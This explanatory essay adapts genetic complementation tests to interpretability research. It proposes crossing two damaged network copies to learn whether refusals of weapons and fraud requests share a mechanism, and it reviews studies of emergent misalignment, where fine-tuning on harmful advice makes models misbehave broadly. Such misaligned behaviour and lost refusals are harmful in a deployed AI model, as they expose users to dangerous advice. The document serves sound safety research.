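Other geneticists use the word too, and call this explanation the poison model. Yook describes a case from the worm's nerve cells, which release chemical signals from small sacs that fuse with the cell's outer membrane. The protein UNC-13 prepares the sacs by binding to another protein, syntaxin, which is made by the gene *unc-64*. The *unc-13* mutation *n2813*, which leaves UNC-13 partly working, is recessive but does not complement mutations in *unc-64*. A null allele of *unc-13*, ordinarily a worse defect, fully complements a null allele of *unc-64*, so a worm can manage with half the usual amount of each protein. The faulty UNC-13 in *n2813* probably still binds to syntaxin and keeps it out of use.

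When mutations in two genes fail to complement, the proteins those genes encode do not necessarily touch. The *n2813* mutation also failed to complement mutations in *unc-104* and *dpy-23*, whose proteins are not known to touch UNC-13 but affect the supply of materials at the same site. It did complement mutations in several genes with no direct role in the release of the sacs. So the failures do seem to identify genes that serve one process, but they don't reliably show how those genes are connected. Many geneticists have searched for second-site noncomplementation in the hope of finding interacting proteins. Hawley and Gilliland conclude that it has been far more effective to start with a mutation whose effect is already partly visible in a single copy and search for others that make it worse.

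Two genes can also fail to complement without any faulty protein. Dietzel, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2012), in *MTH1 and RGT1 demonstrate combined haploinsufficiency in regulation of the hexose transporter*, studied yeast that lacked a sensor for low levels of glucose. Without the sensor, the proteins Mth1 and Rgt1 stay together on the DNA and keep the genes for sugar transport switched off, so the yeast cannot grow on very little glucose. Deleting both copies of either *MTH1* or *RGT1* switches the transport genes on and lets the yeast grow, so growth is the mutant trait here.

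On one growth medium, deleting a single copy of either gene had no visible effect, but deleting one copy of each let the yeast grow. Dietzel and colleagues had removed the genes entirely, so they could rule out a poisonous mutant protein. They concluded that there were too few Mth1–Rgt1 complexes to keep the transport genes off. The activity of one transport gene, *HXT2*, fits that account. It was 2.8 units in yeast without the sensor, 26.6 when they also deleted one copy of each repressor gene, and 323.8 in normal yeast. When they deleted *HXT2* as well, the yeast could no longer grow.

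Geneticists call this explanation the dosage model. It probably also explains why the *TUB3* mutation in the yeast experiment failed to complement the *TUB1* mutation, because a null allele of *TUB3* failed just as badly. Both genes encode α-tubulin, and the two mutations together seem to leave the cell short of it.

Null alleles therefore remove one cause of second-site noncomplementation but not the other, a shortage of gene product. To detect a shortage, a geneticist has to map the mutations or, if they lie on the same chromosome, build the cis control. Mapping works when the mutations lie on different chromosomes, because they then cannot be in the same gene.

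### One mutation that damages two genes

Mapping helps less when two genes share DNA. Nerve cells that signal with acetylcholine use the worm genes *cha-1* and *unc-17*. *cha-1* codes for an enzyme that makes acetylcholine, and *unc-17* codes for a protein that loads it into the sacs. The worm makes the RNA for both from a single stretch of DNA, which it splices in two different ways. Geneticists call this arrangement a complex locus. Mutations in the two genes cause very similar defects in movement and growth.

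Most *unc-17* mutations complement *cha-1* mutations, as mutations in different genes should. But Yook lists three that fail to complement mutations in either gene. One is a deletion between the two coding regions that removes sequences needed for processing the RNA. The other two lie somewhere in the region the genes share at their start, and probably disrupt the regulation of both. Each of the three affects both genes, so the failures are correct. It would be a mistake to merge all the *unc-17* and *cha-1* mutations into one group just because one of these three fails to complement mutations in both genes.

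Crosses between *unc-17* and *cha-1* mutants look much like those with *lin-3*. In both cases, two mutations complement each other and a third complements neither. With *lin-3*, the third is a null allele of a single gene, while with *unc-17* and *cha-1* it damages two genes at once. Geneticists couldn't settle whether the *unc-17*/*cha-1* locus was one gene or two until they had studied its DNA and RNA directly.

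### Checking the mutations before crossing them

Many of these errors are easier to avoid if the geneticist knows what each mutation does alone. Both mutations must be recessive, although a partly dominant one may still be usable if a single copy has a clearly different effect from two. A single working copy of each gene must also be enough for a normal result. These requirements must hold under the conditions of the actual test, because a mutation that is recessive on one medium may not be recessive on another. When Dietzel and colleagues grew their yeast on a different medium, deleting one copy of *RGT1* was enough to produce some growth, and deleting one copy of *MTH1* had a smaller effect.

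The two mutations need not look alike, and having one copy of each may be worse than having two copies of either. Null alleles are better for the test if the organism can survive with them, because the geneticist knows that a null copy contributes nothing, good or bad.

With other alleles, the geneticist has to rely on assumptions about what the faulty protein can still do. Wittes and Greenwald (2022), in *Genetic analysis of DAF-18/PTEN missense mutants for the ability to maintain quiescence*, found that one such assumption was probably wrong. The worm gene *daf-18* corresponds to the human tumour suppressor gene *PTEN*, and its protein removes phosphate groups from certain fats and from other proteins. Earlier researchers had used two mutations to separate these activities. They assumed that the G174E protein had lost mainly its activity on fats, and the D137A protein mainly its activity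 on proteins. If a trait was normal with one mutation and abnormal with the other, they could infer which activity the trait needed.

Wittes and Greenwald applied the idea to dauer larvae, a dormant stage that young worms enter when conditions are bad. The reproductive organs normally stop developing in these larvae, but they keep developing if *daf-18* is missing. If each of the two mutations removed a different activity and left the other intact, a worm with one copy of each mutation would have both activities, and its reproductive organs should stop developing as usual. This would be intragenic complementation, as in *lin-3*. But the mutations failed to complement each other, and Wittes and Greenwald concluded that at least one of them was less selective than people had supposed.

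They also found that worms with two copies of either mutation were more abnormal than worms with no *daf-18* at all, so the faulty proteins apparently do harm themselves. This makes the failed cross harder to interpret, because each mutation might be as selective as claimed while the two proteins interfere with each other. Comparing each mutation opposite a normal copy, a null allele and the other mutation would help distinguish interference from a lack of selectivity. For example, if D137A were worse opposite G174E than opposite a null allele, the G174E protein would plausibly be causing the extra harm.

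### Traits that vary by degree

Unlike white or red eye colour in flies, many traits vary by degree, and the natural differences between two strains may involve dozens of genes. In these cases, geneticists use a quantitative complementation test. *Naturally Segregating Variation at Ugt86Dd Contributes to Nicotine Resistance in Drosophila melanogaster* (Highfill, Tran and colleagues, 2017) examines why larvae from one fruit fly strain, A4, survived nicotine better than those from another, A3. An earlier study had traced about half of the heritable variation in resistance to a region that includes ten related detoxification genes.

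They crossed females of each strain with males that carried a deletion in the region, and also with control males that had the region intact. This gave four kinds of offspring. They put the larvae on food containing nicotine, usually 30 to a vial, recorded the fraction that became adults, and analysed the results with the model

$$y = \mu + S + D + (S \times D)$$

Here $y$ is survival, $\mu$ is the overall mean, $S$ is the effect of the strain (A3 or A4), and $D$ is the effect of the deletion. The interaction term, $S \times D$, measures how much the deletion's effect differs between the two strains.

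With invented figures, the four results might be as follows.

| | Intact region from the father | Deletion from the father |
|---|---|---|
| A4 mother | 80% survive | 70% survive |
| A3 mother | 70% survive | 20% survive |

The deletion lowers the result for A4's offspring by only 10 percentage points, because their mother gave them a good copy of whatever is missing. It lowers the result for A3's offspring by 50 points. The 40-point difference is the interaction, and if it is statistically significant, the geneticist says that A3 and the deletion fail to complement. If the two strains' copies of the region were equally good, the deletion should lower both results by about the same amount, even if A3 were weaker for other reasons.

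Deletions that removed different subsets of the detoxification genes revealed such differences between A3 and A4. Highfill and colleagues then found that A3 is missing 22 letters of DNA from one of these genes, *Ugt86Dd*. When they edited a relatively resistant version of the gene to create similar damage, the flies' resistance fell sharply. The editing was important because a significant interaction can come from outside the region under test. A3 could have had a weak gene elsewhere that mattered only when the fly was also short of a detoxification enzyme. This would be another case of second-site noncomplementation, this time in a quantitative trait.

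Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose a deletion reduces survival from 80% to 40% in one strain and from 40% to 20% in the other. The losses are 40 and 20 points, so there is an interaction if the geneticist compares differences. But the deletion halves survival in both strains, so there is none if the geneticist compares ratios. Neither scale is wrong in itself. A researcher measuring a model's refusals would also have to choose one, and it is better to choose before seeing the results.

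### The same cross in two kinds of fly

Even a careful cross tests two mutations alongside thousands of other genes. In *How well do you know your mutation*, Chandler, Chari and colleagues (2017) examined how much these other genes matter. They repeatedly bred mutations in two fruit fly genes that affect the wings, *scalloped* and *vestigial*, into two common laboratory strains, Samarkand and Oregon-R. This gave them flies with the same mutation whose remaining DNA came almost entirely from one strain or the other. They then combined pairs of mutations in the same gene, measured the wings, and counted two mutations as complementing if the measurements overlapped with the normal range.

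At 24 °C, the *scalloped* mutations *ETX4* and *E3* complemented each other in Samarkand flies but not in Oregon-R flies. Two laboratories using different strains could therefore have done this cross correctly and reported opposite results.

The ranking of the mutations from mild to severe and the results of many crosses stayed much the same in both strains. Some of these crosses break the usual rule. For instance, two of the most severe *vestigial* mutations complement each other almost completely, apparently because regulatory DNA on one chromosome can control the copy of the gene on the partner chromosome. The strain made surprisingly little difference to how well these two mutations complemented each other.

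The strain mattered most when a combination of mutations had a moderate effect. A very mild combination leaves the wing nearly normal whatever the fly's other genes are, and a very severe one leaves little wing for them to influence. In between, small differences elsewhere in the DNA can move a fly across the line. Testing each mutation separately did not always show whether the strain would matter for the combination. Flies with two copies of the *scalloped* mutation *sd¹* looked much the same in the Samarkand and Oregon-R strains, and so did flies with two copies of another, *G0309*. But flies with one copy of each had clearly different wings in the two strains.

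Temperature can also change whether two mutations complement each other, although it had only a modest effect on these wings. Stearns and Botstein found a *TUB2* mutation that complemented several other *TUB2* mutations at 14 °C, including one that by itself stopped growth completely at that temperature. At 11 °C it complemented none of them.

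## How to cross two damaged networks

No one seems to have published a complementation test on a language model. The design in this section adapts the genetic test, although researchers have already run experiments that include parts of it.

A geneticist starts with one trait, such as white eyes, and two mutations that each produce it, and asks whether the mutations hit the same gene. Someone who asks whether an AI's refusals of weapons requests and fraud requests share a mechanism starts with two traits instead, which in genetics would be a question about pleiotropy.

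The direct way to look for pleiotropy is to damage the network once and measure both behaviours. If the model stops refusing weapons requests but still refuses fraud requests, whatever the lesion destroyed was not necessary for refusing fraud. If both refusals disappear, the lesion may have hit one shared part or two separate parts. Two separate hits are hard to rule out when the lesion is made by fine-tuning, which can change millions of weights.

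Complementation can help here if the researcher finds one lesion by testing weapons refusals and another by testing fraud refusals, then crosses the two. Brenner did something similar when he traced both drug resistance and poor movement in worms to three shared genes.

The cross is only worth running if both lesions remove at least one of the same behaviours. If one removes only weapons refusals and the other removes only fraud refusals, each damaged network still has what the other lacks, so recovery is expected. The cross is useful when a model fine-tuned to help with weapons also stops refusing fraud requests, a model fine-tuned to help with fraud also stops refusing weapons requests, and nobody knows whether the two rounds of training damaged the same mechanism.

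### Two lesions in one network

Ablating both sites in a single network cannot show whether the two lesions hit the same part or different ones. This network is what geneticists call a double mutant. It has no intact copy of either part to restore the lost function, so the behaviour fails in both cases.

A double mutant measures interaction, which is the difference between the damage from two lesions together and the sum of their separate effects. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general formula for activation patching. For two components it reduces to

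$$Y_0 - Y_{12} = (Y_0 - Y_1) + (Y_0 - Y_2) + I_{12}$$

Here $Y_0$ is the model's score when nothing is replaced, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the scores after replacing one component, $Y_{12}$ is the score after replacing both, and $I_{12}$ is the interaction. Suppose a behaviour has a score of 1 and needs both components. Losing either one lowers the score by 1 point, and so does losing both, so the interaction is −1. If either component is enough on its own, losing one leaves the score unchanged and losing both lowers it by 1 point, so the interaction is +1.

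These interactions can be large in real networks. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, its score on a name-completion task fell by 3.68 points. The score fell further when they disabled only the 26 heads in the circuit for that task. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) studied DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences. They identified two rows of weights, each of which produces one number in the output of an MLP block. Disabling both rows together did more damage than the sum of the effects of disabling each one alone.

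Testing one site at a time can miss such interactions. Patching an early head usually also changes a later head that depends on it, while patching the later head leaves the early one normal. Neither experiment covers the case where the early head has changed but the later one keeps its normal output.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, add the missing runs by replacing the later head's output both with the early head normal and with it changed, then comparing the two effects. For one connected pair of heads in GPT-2 small, changing the early head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. This pair was nearly additive, at least when the experimenters fixed the later head's output. In a normal run, the later head would also respond to the change in its input.

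All of this helps researchers learn how two known parts work together. But if they don't know where two lesions are, putting both in one network won't show whether the lesions damage the same part.

### Two copies and one stream

A cross needs two copies of every part. The researcher can take two copies of the same model and connect them to a single residual stream. At each step, both copies of a component receive the same stream as input, and the combined network adds the average of their two outputs to that stream:

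$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_c \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f_c^{(1)}(x) + f_c^{(2)}(x)\right]$$

The sum runs over the components $c$ that act at that step, and $f_c^{(1)}$ and $f_c^{(2)}$ are the two copies of each one. If both copies of the model are intact, the average equals the ordinary output, so the combined network behaves exactly like the original. Researchers can easily check their code by testing this case.

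The correspondence with genetics is then as follows.

| Genetics | Networks |
|---|---|
| Trait | Behaviour, such as declining a fraud request |
| Gene | Component, or one function of a component |
| Mutation | Lesion |
| Null allele | Full ablation of a component |
| Two chromosomes of a pair | Two copies of the network |
| Cell in which the products of both chromosomes mix | Shared residual stream |
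| Recessive mutation | Lesion that leaves the behaviour intact when the other copy is normal |

The shared stream is essential because it lets each network use signals from the other. Suppose the first network has lost its harm detector and the second has lost the block that turns a harm signal into a weapons refusal. In the combined network, the harm signal from the second copy can reach the intact weapons block in the first. If the researcher instead ran the two networks separately, neither would refuse, and averaging their final logits would not help. Similarly, two white-flowered plants with different broken enzymes stay white when grown side by side, but in a cross, the compound made by one plant's enzyme can reach the working enzyme from the other.

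A component's normal contribution is a full dose, or 1. Let $A$ be the set of components that the first lesion disables and $B$ the set that the second disables. In trans, each copy of the network has a different lesion. In cis, one copy has both lesions and the other is intact.

| Component | Both lesions in a single network | Trans | Cis |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neither set | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In $A$ or $B$ but not both | 0 | ½ | ½ |
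| In both sets | 0 | 0 | ½ |

If the two lesions change different components, the trans and cis arrangements have exactly the same outputs. This is true even if the lesions alter weights instead of disabling components, because both copies of a component receive the same input and their outputs are averaged, so it doesn't matter which copy is changed. Any difference between trans and cis must therefore come from components that both lesions changed. However, two lesions can change the same component without producing a difference.

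Adding the two copies' outputs instead of averaging them would keep a component at full dose when it works in only one copy, but would double every component that works in both. Averaging halves the dose of a component that works in only one copy, which may be too little for the behaviour. The researcher therefore has to cross each damaged copy with an intact one first to check that half a dose is enough, just as a geneticist checks that a mutation is recessive.

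Half a dose can be harmful. Tzanakakis and colleagues halved one prominent row in each of 22 models of text or DNA and measured the change in the model's loss (its average prediction error). The loss often barely changed, and in some models it fell, but in others it rose by more than 300%. Halving a component's output also may not halve its effect, because transformers rescale the stream before later components use it.

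### A worked example

The made-up model has one harm detector ($g$) and separate blocks for refusing weapons requests ($w$) and fraud requests ($f$). It refuses a weapons request if $g \times w$ is at least 0.4 and a fraud request if $g \times f$ is at least 0.4. At full dose each part equals 1, so both products are 1 and the model refuses both requests.

Each lesion is recessive. For example, if one copy of $g$ is missing, $g$ is 0.5 and both products are 0.5, which is still enough. The next table shows three pairs of lesions. Each cell lists the weapons product first and the fraud product second.

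| Lesions | Both in a single network | Trans | Cis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in $w$, one in $f$ | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both in $g$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| One in $w$, one in $g$ | 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5 |

The double mutant fails at everything in all three cases, so it can't tell them apart.

Crossing the lesions in $w$ and $f$ restores both refusals. This is consistent with the two refusals depending on separate parts, but it adds little evidence, because each lesion alone had left the other refusal intact.

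When both lesions are in $g$, the trans network has no working harm detector and refuses neither request. The cis network has a working detector at half dose and refuses both. This pattern is expected if the two refusals depend on one part and each lesion has broken it.

The lesions in $w$ and $g$ are in different parts, but the trans network does not refuse weapons requests because each part is at half dose, and half times half is only a quarter. The cis network fails by the same amount, which points to a shortage. Without the cis result, the trans failure could be mistaken for two lesions in the same part. The yeast with two faulty tubulin genes may have had the same shortage, with a quarter of the normal number of good pairs. Both networks still refuse fraud requests because $f$ is at full dose.

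This last result depends on the threshold. If 0.2 were enough for refusal, the lesions in $w$ and $g$ would complement each other. A longer chain would be more fragile. With five parts in a row at half dose, the product is $1/32$, or about 0.03, so a lesion that affected all five would prevent refusal even when the other copy was intact. The researcher could then compare trans with cis by measuring the probability of refusal instead of counting refusals, but would have to choose a scale, which is also a problem for the quantitative test in fruit flies.

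### When the researcher does not know where the damage is

A researcher who made both lesions by ablation has little reason to cross them to find out whether they overlap, because comparing the two lists of ablated components will show it. Geneticists in the 1950s had no such lists, which is why the complementation test was so valuable.

The nearest equivalent to a pair of mutants is two models fine-tuned separately from the same original. We can inspect every changed weight, but it isn't clear which changes removed the behaviour. These lesions also suit the complementation test least, because fine-tuning tends to change nearly every component it can reach. The two models will therefore have changes in almost all the same components, even if the changes that removed the behaviour are in different places.

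The cis control is also difficult to build. The obvious method is to add both sets of weight changes to one copy of the network. Suppose a head normally outputs 1 and each fine-tuning run lowers that by 1, to 0. In trans, both copies of the head output 0, so their average is 0. In cis, the two changes together might lower the damaged copy's output to −1, which also averages to 0 with the intact copy's 1. The control then fails, and the researcher could mistake damage to a shared part for a shortage. The researcher could instead train the first damaged model on the second set of examples, but if the behaviour is already gone, that training may change very little.

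It would be better to cross the fine-tuned model with a panel of copies, each with one component fully ablated. In trans, that component's output comes only from the fine-tuned copy. The cis control moves the ablation to the fine-tuned copy and keeps everything else the same, so the output comes only from the intact copy. If the behaviour fails in trans and survives in cis, fine-tuning must have damaged that component. The researcher could repeat this for the other fine-tuned model and compare the results. Geneticists use chromosomes with known deletions in much the same way.

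The panel would also help with components that do two jobs. Suppose a single attention head carries one harm signal for weapons and another for fraud, along different directions. One fine-tuning run destroys the first signal and the other destroys the second. When the researcher crosses the two models, each supplies the signal that the other lacks, and both refusals may return. The simple test gave a similarly misleading result for the worm gene *lin-3*. A copy with the whole head ablated would fail to complement either lesion, showing that both lesions are in the same head. Whether the two refusals count as sharing a mechanism depends on whether the researcher defines a mechanism as the head or as the signals it carries.

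### Moving activations and moving weights

A simpler way to compare fine-tuned models is to move one part's activation from one model to the other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method as cross-model activation patching. Both models get the same prompt, whereas ordinary patching uses one model and two prompts.

Researchers studied Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it, two of them on arithmetic. The models read a description of seven boxes and had to say which object was in one of them. Llama-7B answered 66% of the questions correctly, and the arithmetic models answered 82% correctly without having been trained on the task. The researchers found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could match its full accuracy with the other heads ablated. The same heads in the arithmetic models, without any adjustment, reached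 88% or 89% of those models' full accuracy.

To find the source of the improvement, they copied the outputs of different groups of heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Copying just the group that fetches the name of the object was enough to raise Llama-7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned models. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) used a related method on a name-completion task, copying each head's attention pattern (how much it draws on each earlier position) from a fine-tuned model into the original. It found that every head in the original circuit had become better at its function.

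These results suggest that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. But they don't show which weights were responsible, because an activation depends on everything computed before it. The heads that fetch the object may have improved, or they may have received better information from earlier heads. Prakash and colleagues suspect that both happened.

Damage to an early part of a network changes the activations of later parts even if their weights are intact, whereas a mutation in one gene does not usually change the enzyme that another gene encodes. In the invented network, a copy without $g$ sends no harm signal to $w$, so $w$ has nothing to turn into a refusal. If the researcher copied the activation of $w$ from this copy into an intact network, weapons refusals would stop, and $w$ would seem broken. The two-copy design avoids this error because both copies of $w$ receive the same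 input.

Moving the weights avoids it too. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, start with a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. They replace the weights of one component in the base model with the corresponding weights from the trained model, keep the prompt the same, and measure how much of the difference between the models disappears. For a component $c$, the score is the average over many prompts of

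$$\frac{F(\text{base model with trained } c) - F(\text{base model})}{F(\text{trained model}) - F(\text{base model})}$$

$F$ measures how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer aligns with a direction for the instruction. A score of 1 means the component's new weights closed the whole gap. Sun and colleagues replace only some of an attention head's weights, because in many models several heads share the rest. The method could therefore miss a change in the shared weights.

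When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to answer in capital letters, activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly identified neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the top heads from activation patching sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it. The neurons from weight patching did better on both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that training probably stored much of the ability in the early neurons, and that the heads collect and route a signal that starts elsewhere.

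They also tried something close to a transfer test. They selected 2,000 early neurons for each of six kinds of instruction, restored each set, and tested it on all six kinds. Recovery was usually strongest for the kind of instruction the neurons were selected for, with some recovery for the others. So the six behaviours seem to work in a similar way but use partly different neurons.

Testing every neuron with exact weight patching took about 25 hours for Llama-3.2-3B and about 20 days for Llama-2-13B. An approximation took 6 and 28 seconds, respectively, but recovered only 80% and 49% of the top neurons.

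The panel of ablated copies is similar to weight patching. It compares a fine-tuned component with the original, at half strength, in a network where everything else is an average of the two models. A researcher who only wants to locate the damage would probably do better to patch the weights directly. The two-copy cross is more useful as a quick first test of whether two fine-tuned models are likely to have the same damage, before searching for it component by component.

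### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

Model stitching also combines two networks, but in sequence. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple layer, and trained only that layer. The fall in accuracy, which they call the stitching penalty, measures how well the later layers can use what the early ones provide.

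For image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points. The penalty was high when the early layers came from an untrained network, so the connecting layer was not simply learning the task by itself.

Stitching also works to some extent between language models of different sizes. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-2 small to the later layers of GPT-2 medium, and the combined model's loss was 11% higher than GPT-2 medium's. When they stitched Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, the loss was 39% higher than the larger model's. They also moved directions that make a model answer in a particular language from the smaller Gemma to the larger one, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

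Stitching together two damaged copies of one model would be closer to recombination than to complementation. Suppose the first copy has a lesion in layer 10 and the second has one in layer 20. A network with layers 1 to 15 from the second copy and the rest from the first would contain neither lesion. The researcher could find roughly where each lesion is by moving the join up and down. A connecting layer may be unnecessary, since the copies come from the same original and their activations may still be compatible, as those of Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions were.

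In Benzer's phages, recombination could separate mutations that still belonged to one unit of function. Similarly, restoring a behaviour by stitching the two networks together would show that the lesions are in different layers, but those layers might still be consecutive steps of one mechanism.

A low stitching penalty is also weak evidence that two networks work alike. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched clustered random noise into networks trained to classify images. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) points out that the connecting layer only has to produce a small set of activations that are good enough for the task. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that the standard method fails to account for which differences between inputs each network disregards. Two classifiers might stitch together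 well even if one recognises cows by their shape and the other by the grass behind them.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes a way to compare whole models. The method creates variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then checks whether a model's activations are more like those of its own variants than those of the other model. On a name-completion task, average similarity scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of models and 0.13 between them. This could help a researcher decide whether two fine-tuned models still use the same algorithm, but it would not locate what either had lost.

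### Three models with the same fault

Emergent misalignment is the closest existing case to a geneticist's collection of similar mutants. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice might give harmful answers about politics. Researchers can produce the effect with several different datasets, so they have several separately damaged models with the same trait.

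Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, compared models that had become misaligned after training on different datasets. For each model, they found a direction in activation space associated with misaligned answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that the directions from different models were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Soligo and colleagues also reduced misalignment in one model by using the direction from another. This suggests a common cause, but different components could produce the same direction in two models.

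In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components in three models, made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. For each model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far copying a head's output into the original model moved the residual stream along the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models.

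Three random sets of five heads would share at least one head only about once in a thousand tries, but that figure makes an overlap look more significant than it is, because the rankings are not independent. All three models come from the same original, and a head that strongly affects the layer where the researchers measured the direction might rank highly after almost any fine-tuning.

As each model wrote its answers, Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those from the original model. The table gives the percentage of answers that an AI judge rated both misaligned and coherent.

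| Fine-tuned on | No change | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, especially in the finance and sports models, although the test used only nine prompts with 16 answers each.

The last experiment is the closest to a cross. Haseeb and Tahir copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another and measured how strongly the second model preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one. In the finance model, this preference was 0.013. It fell to −0.107 when the heads' outputs came from the original model, and rose again to −0.037 when they came from the medical model. On average, the medical model's heads recovered 59% of the effect of the finance model's own heads. Across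 all six pairings, the recovery ranged from 59% to 119%.

So the heads are partly interchangeable, as they would be if the three models had similar defects. However, Haseeb and Tahir moved activations, which may also carry the effects of changes in earlier layers. They acknowledge this and say their results do not establish that the heads perform the same computation. Their experiment also replaces one damaged part with another, whereas a complementation test would combine two damaged models to see whether they behave normally together.

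Li and colleagues found limits to the similarity between models. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The format of the examples seems to explain part of this difference. When the researchers rewrote the bad medical advice as code and trained a Qwen model on it, the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 to the direction from the original advice.

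They then tried to repair the medical version of Olmo by removing a direction from its activations. Before this change, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned and coherent. Removing the model's own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. Medical and financial advice may therefore cause much the same damage, while insecure code may cause a different kind that leads to similar behaviour.

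These models would be good candidates for a cross. The medical and finance models should fail to complement each other if they have the same damage, and the medical and insecure-code models might complement each other if their damage differs. But first the researcher would have to combine each model with the original. Complementation assumes that the lesion has removed something an intact copy can supply, such as a restraint on harmful advice. Fine-tuning may instead have added a push towards harmful answers. If a model still gives harmful advice when combined with the original, its lesion is dominant and the test can't go ahead.

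It would also be sensible to try the method on a network whose workings are already known. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built an artificial network with some parts that could replace one another and some that worked only in combination. A procedure that learned from trial ablations identified the replaceable parts but did not reliably find the combinations. Researchers interpreting a cross are most likely to confuse a shortage with a shared part when such combinations are involved.

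Another option is a transformer that the program Tracr has compiled from a written algorithm, but most of these would be too easy a test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of them, and in 99 they found practically no interaction between any component and the rest of the network. A cross that works perfectly in such a network could still fail in one where, as with $g$ and $w$, the effect of one part depends on the dose of another.

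## When a damaged network compensates: backup heads in a name-completion task

A cross between two damaged networks is useful only if each lesion removes the behaviour. Sometimes a behaviour survives when a researcher disables the components that produce it, because other components compensate. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

In 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild* explained how this model completes prompts that name two people and then repeat one of the names, as in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The score for each prompt was the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the repeated one. Across 100,000 such prompts, the score averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

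The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads find the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads produce a similar signal by another route. At the last word of the prompt, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) collect this signal and reduce later heads' attention to "John". Three name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it into the residual stream, which raises its logit. Two negative name movers lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

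### The heads that take over

To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, the researchers knocked out all three at once. The score fell by only 5%. Other heads were now supplying the name, and the researchers called the eight strongest of them backup name movers.

In the undamaged model, only four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers. Of the others, two draw equally on both names and copy both, one draws more on the first "John", and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses.

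Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment with their own prompts. Removing the name movers lowered the score from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each alone, added up.

A researcher who removed only the name movers might therefore conclude that the model doesn't need them, even though they do most of the copying in the undamaged model. Suppose the same three heads also served a second task that had no backups. Removing them would ruin the second task but barely affect name completion, so the two tasks would seem to use separate parts. The two-copy cross could not correct this mistake, because it can't use a lesion that leaves the behaviour nearly intact.

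Including the backups did not make the circuit complete. *Interpretability in the Wild* removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model, then compared their scores. For some sets of heads, the scores differed by as much as 3.09 points, or 87% of the model's original score. Most of those sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what the sets had in common.

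### Measuring the compensation

The researchers suspected that GPT-2 small had learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without dropout. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

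They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much a layer's own output raises the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let the later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large, because damage to one layer might also disrupt others.

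The difference comes from changes in later layers. For an ablation at layer $m$, the compensation is

$$C_m = \sum_{l \text{ after } m}\left(D_l^{\text{ablated}} - D_l^{\text{intact}}\right)$$

where $D_l$ is the direct effect of a later layer $l$. As an invented example, suppose a layer contributes 2 points and the researcher removes it. If later layers then contribute 1.4 points more than before, the logit falls by only 0.6, and the network has made up 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues found about that much compensation in the middle layers. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the remaining 30% is often still large enough to notice.

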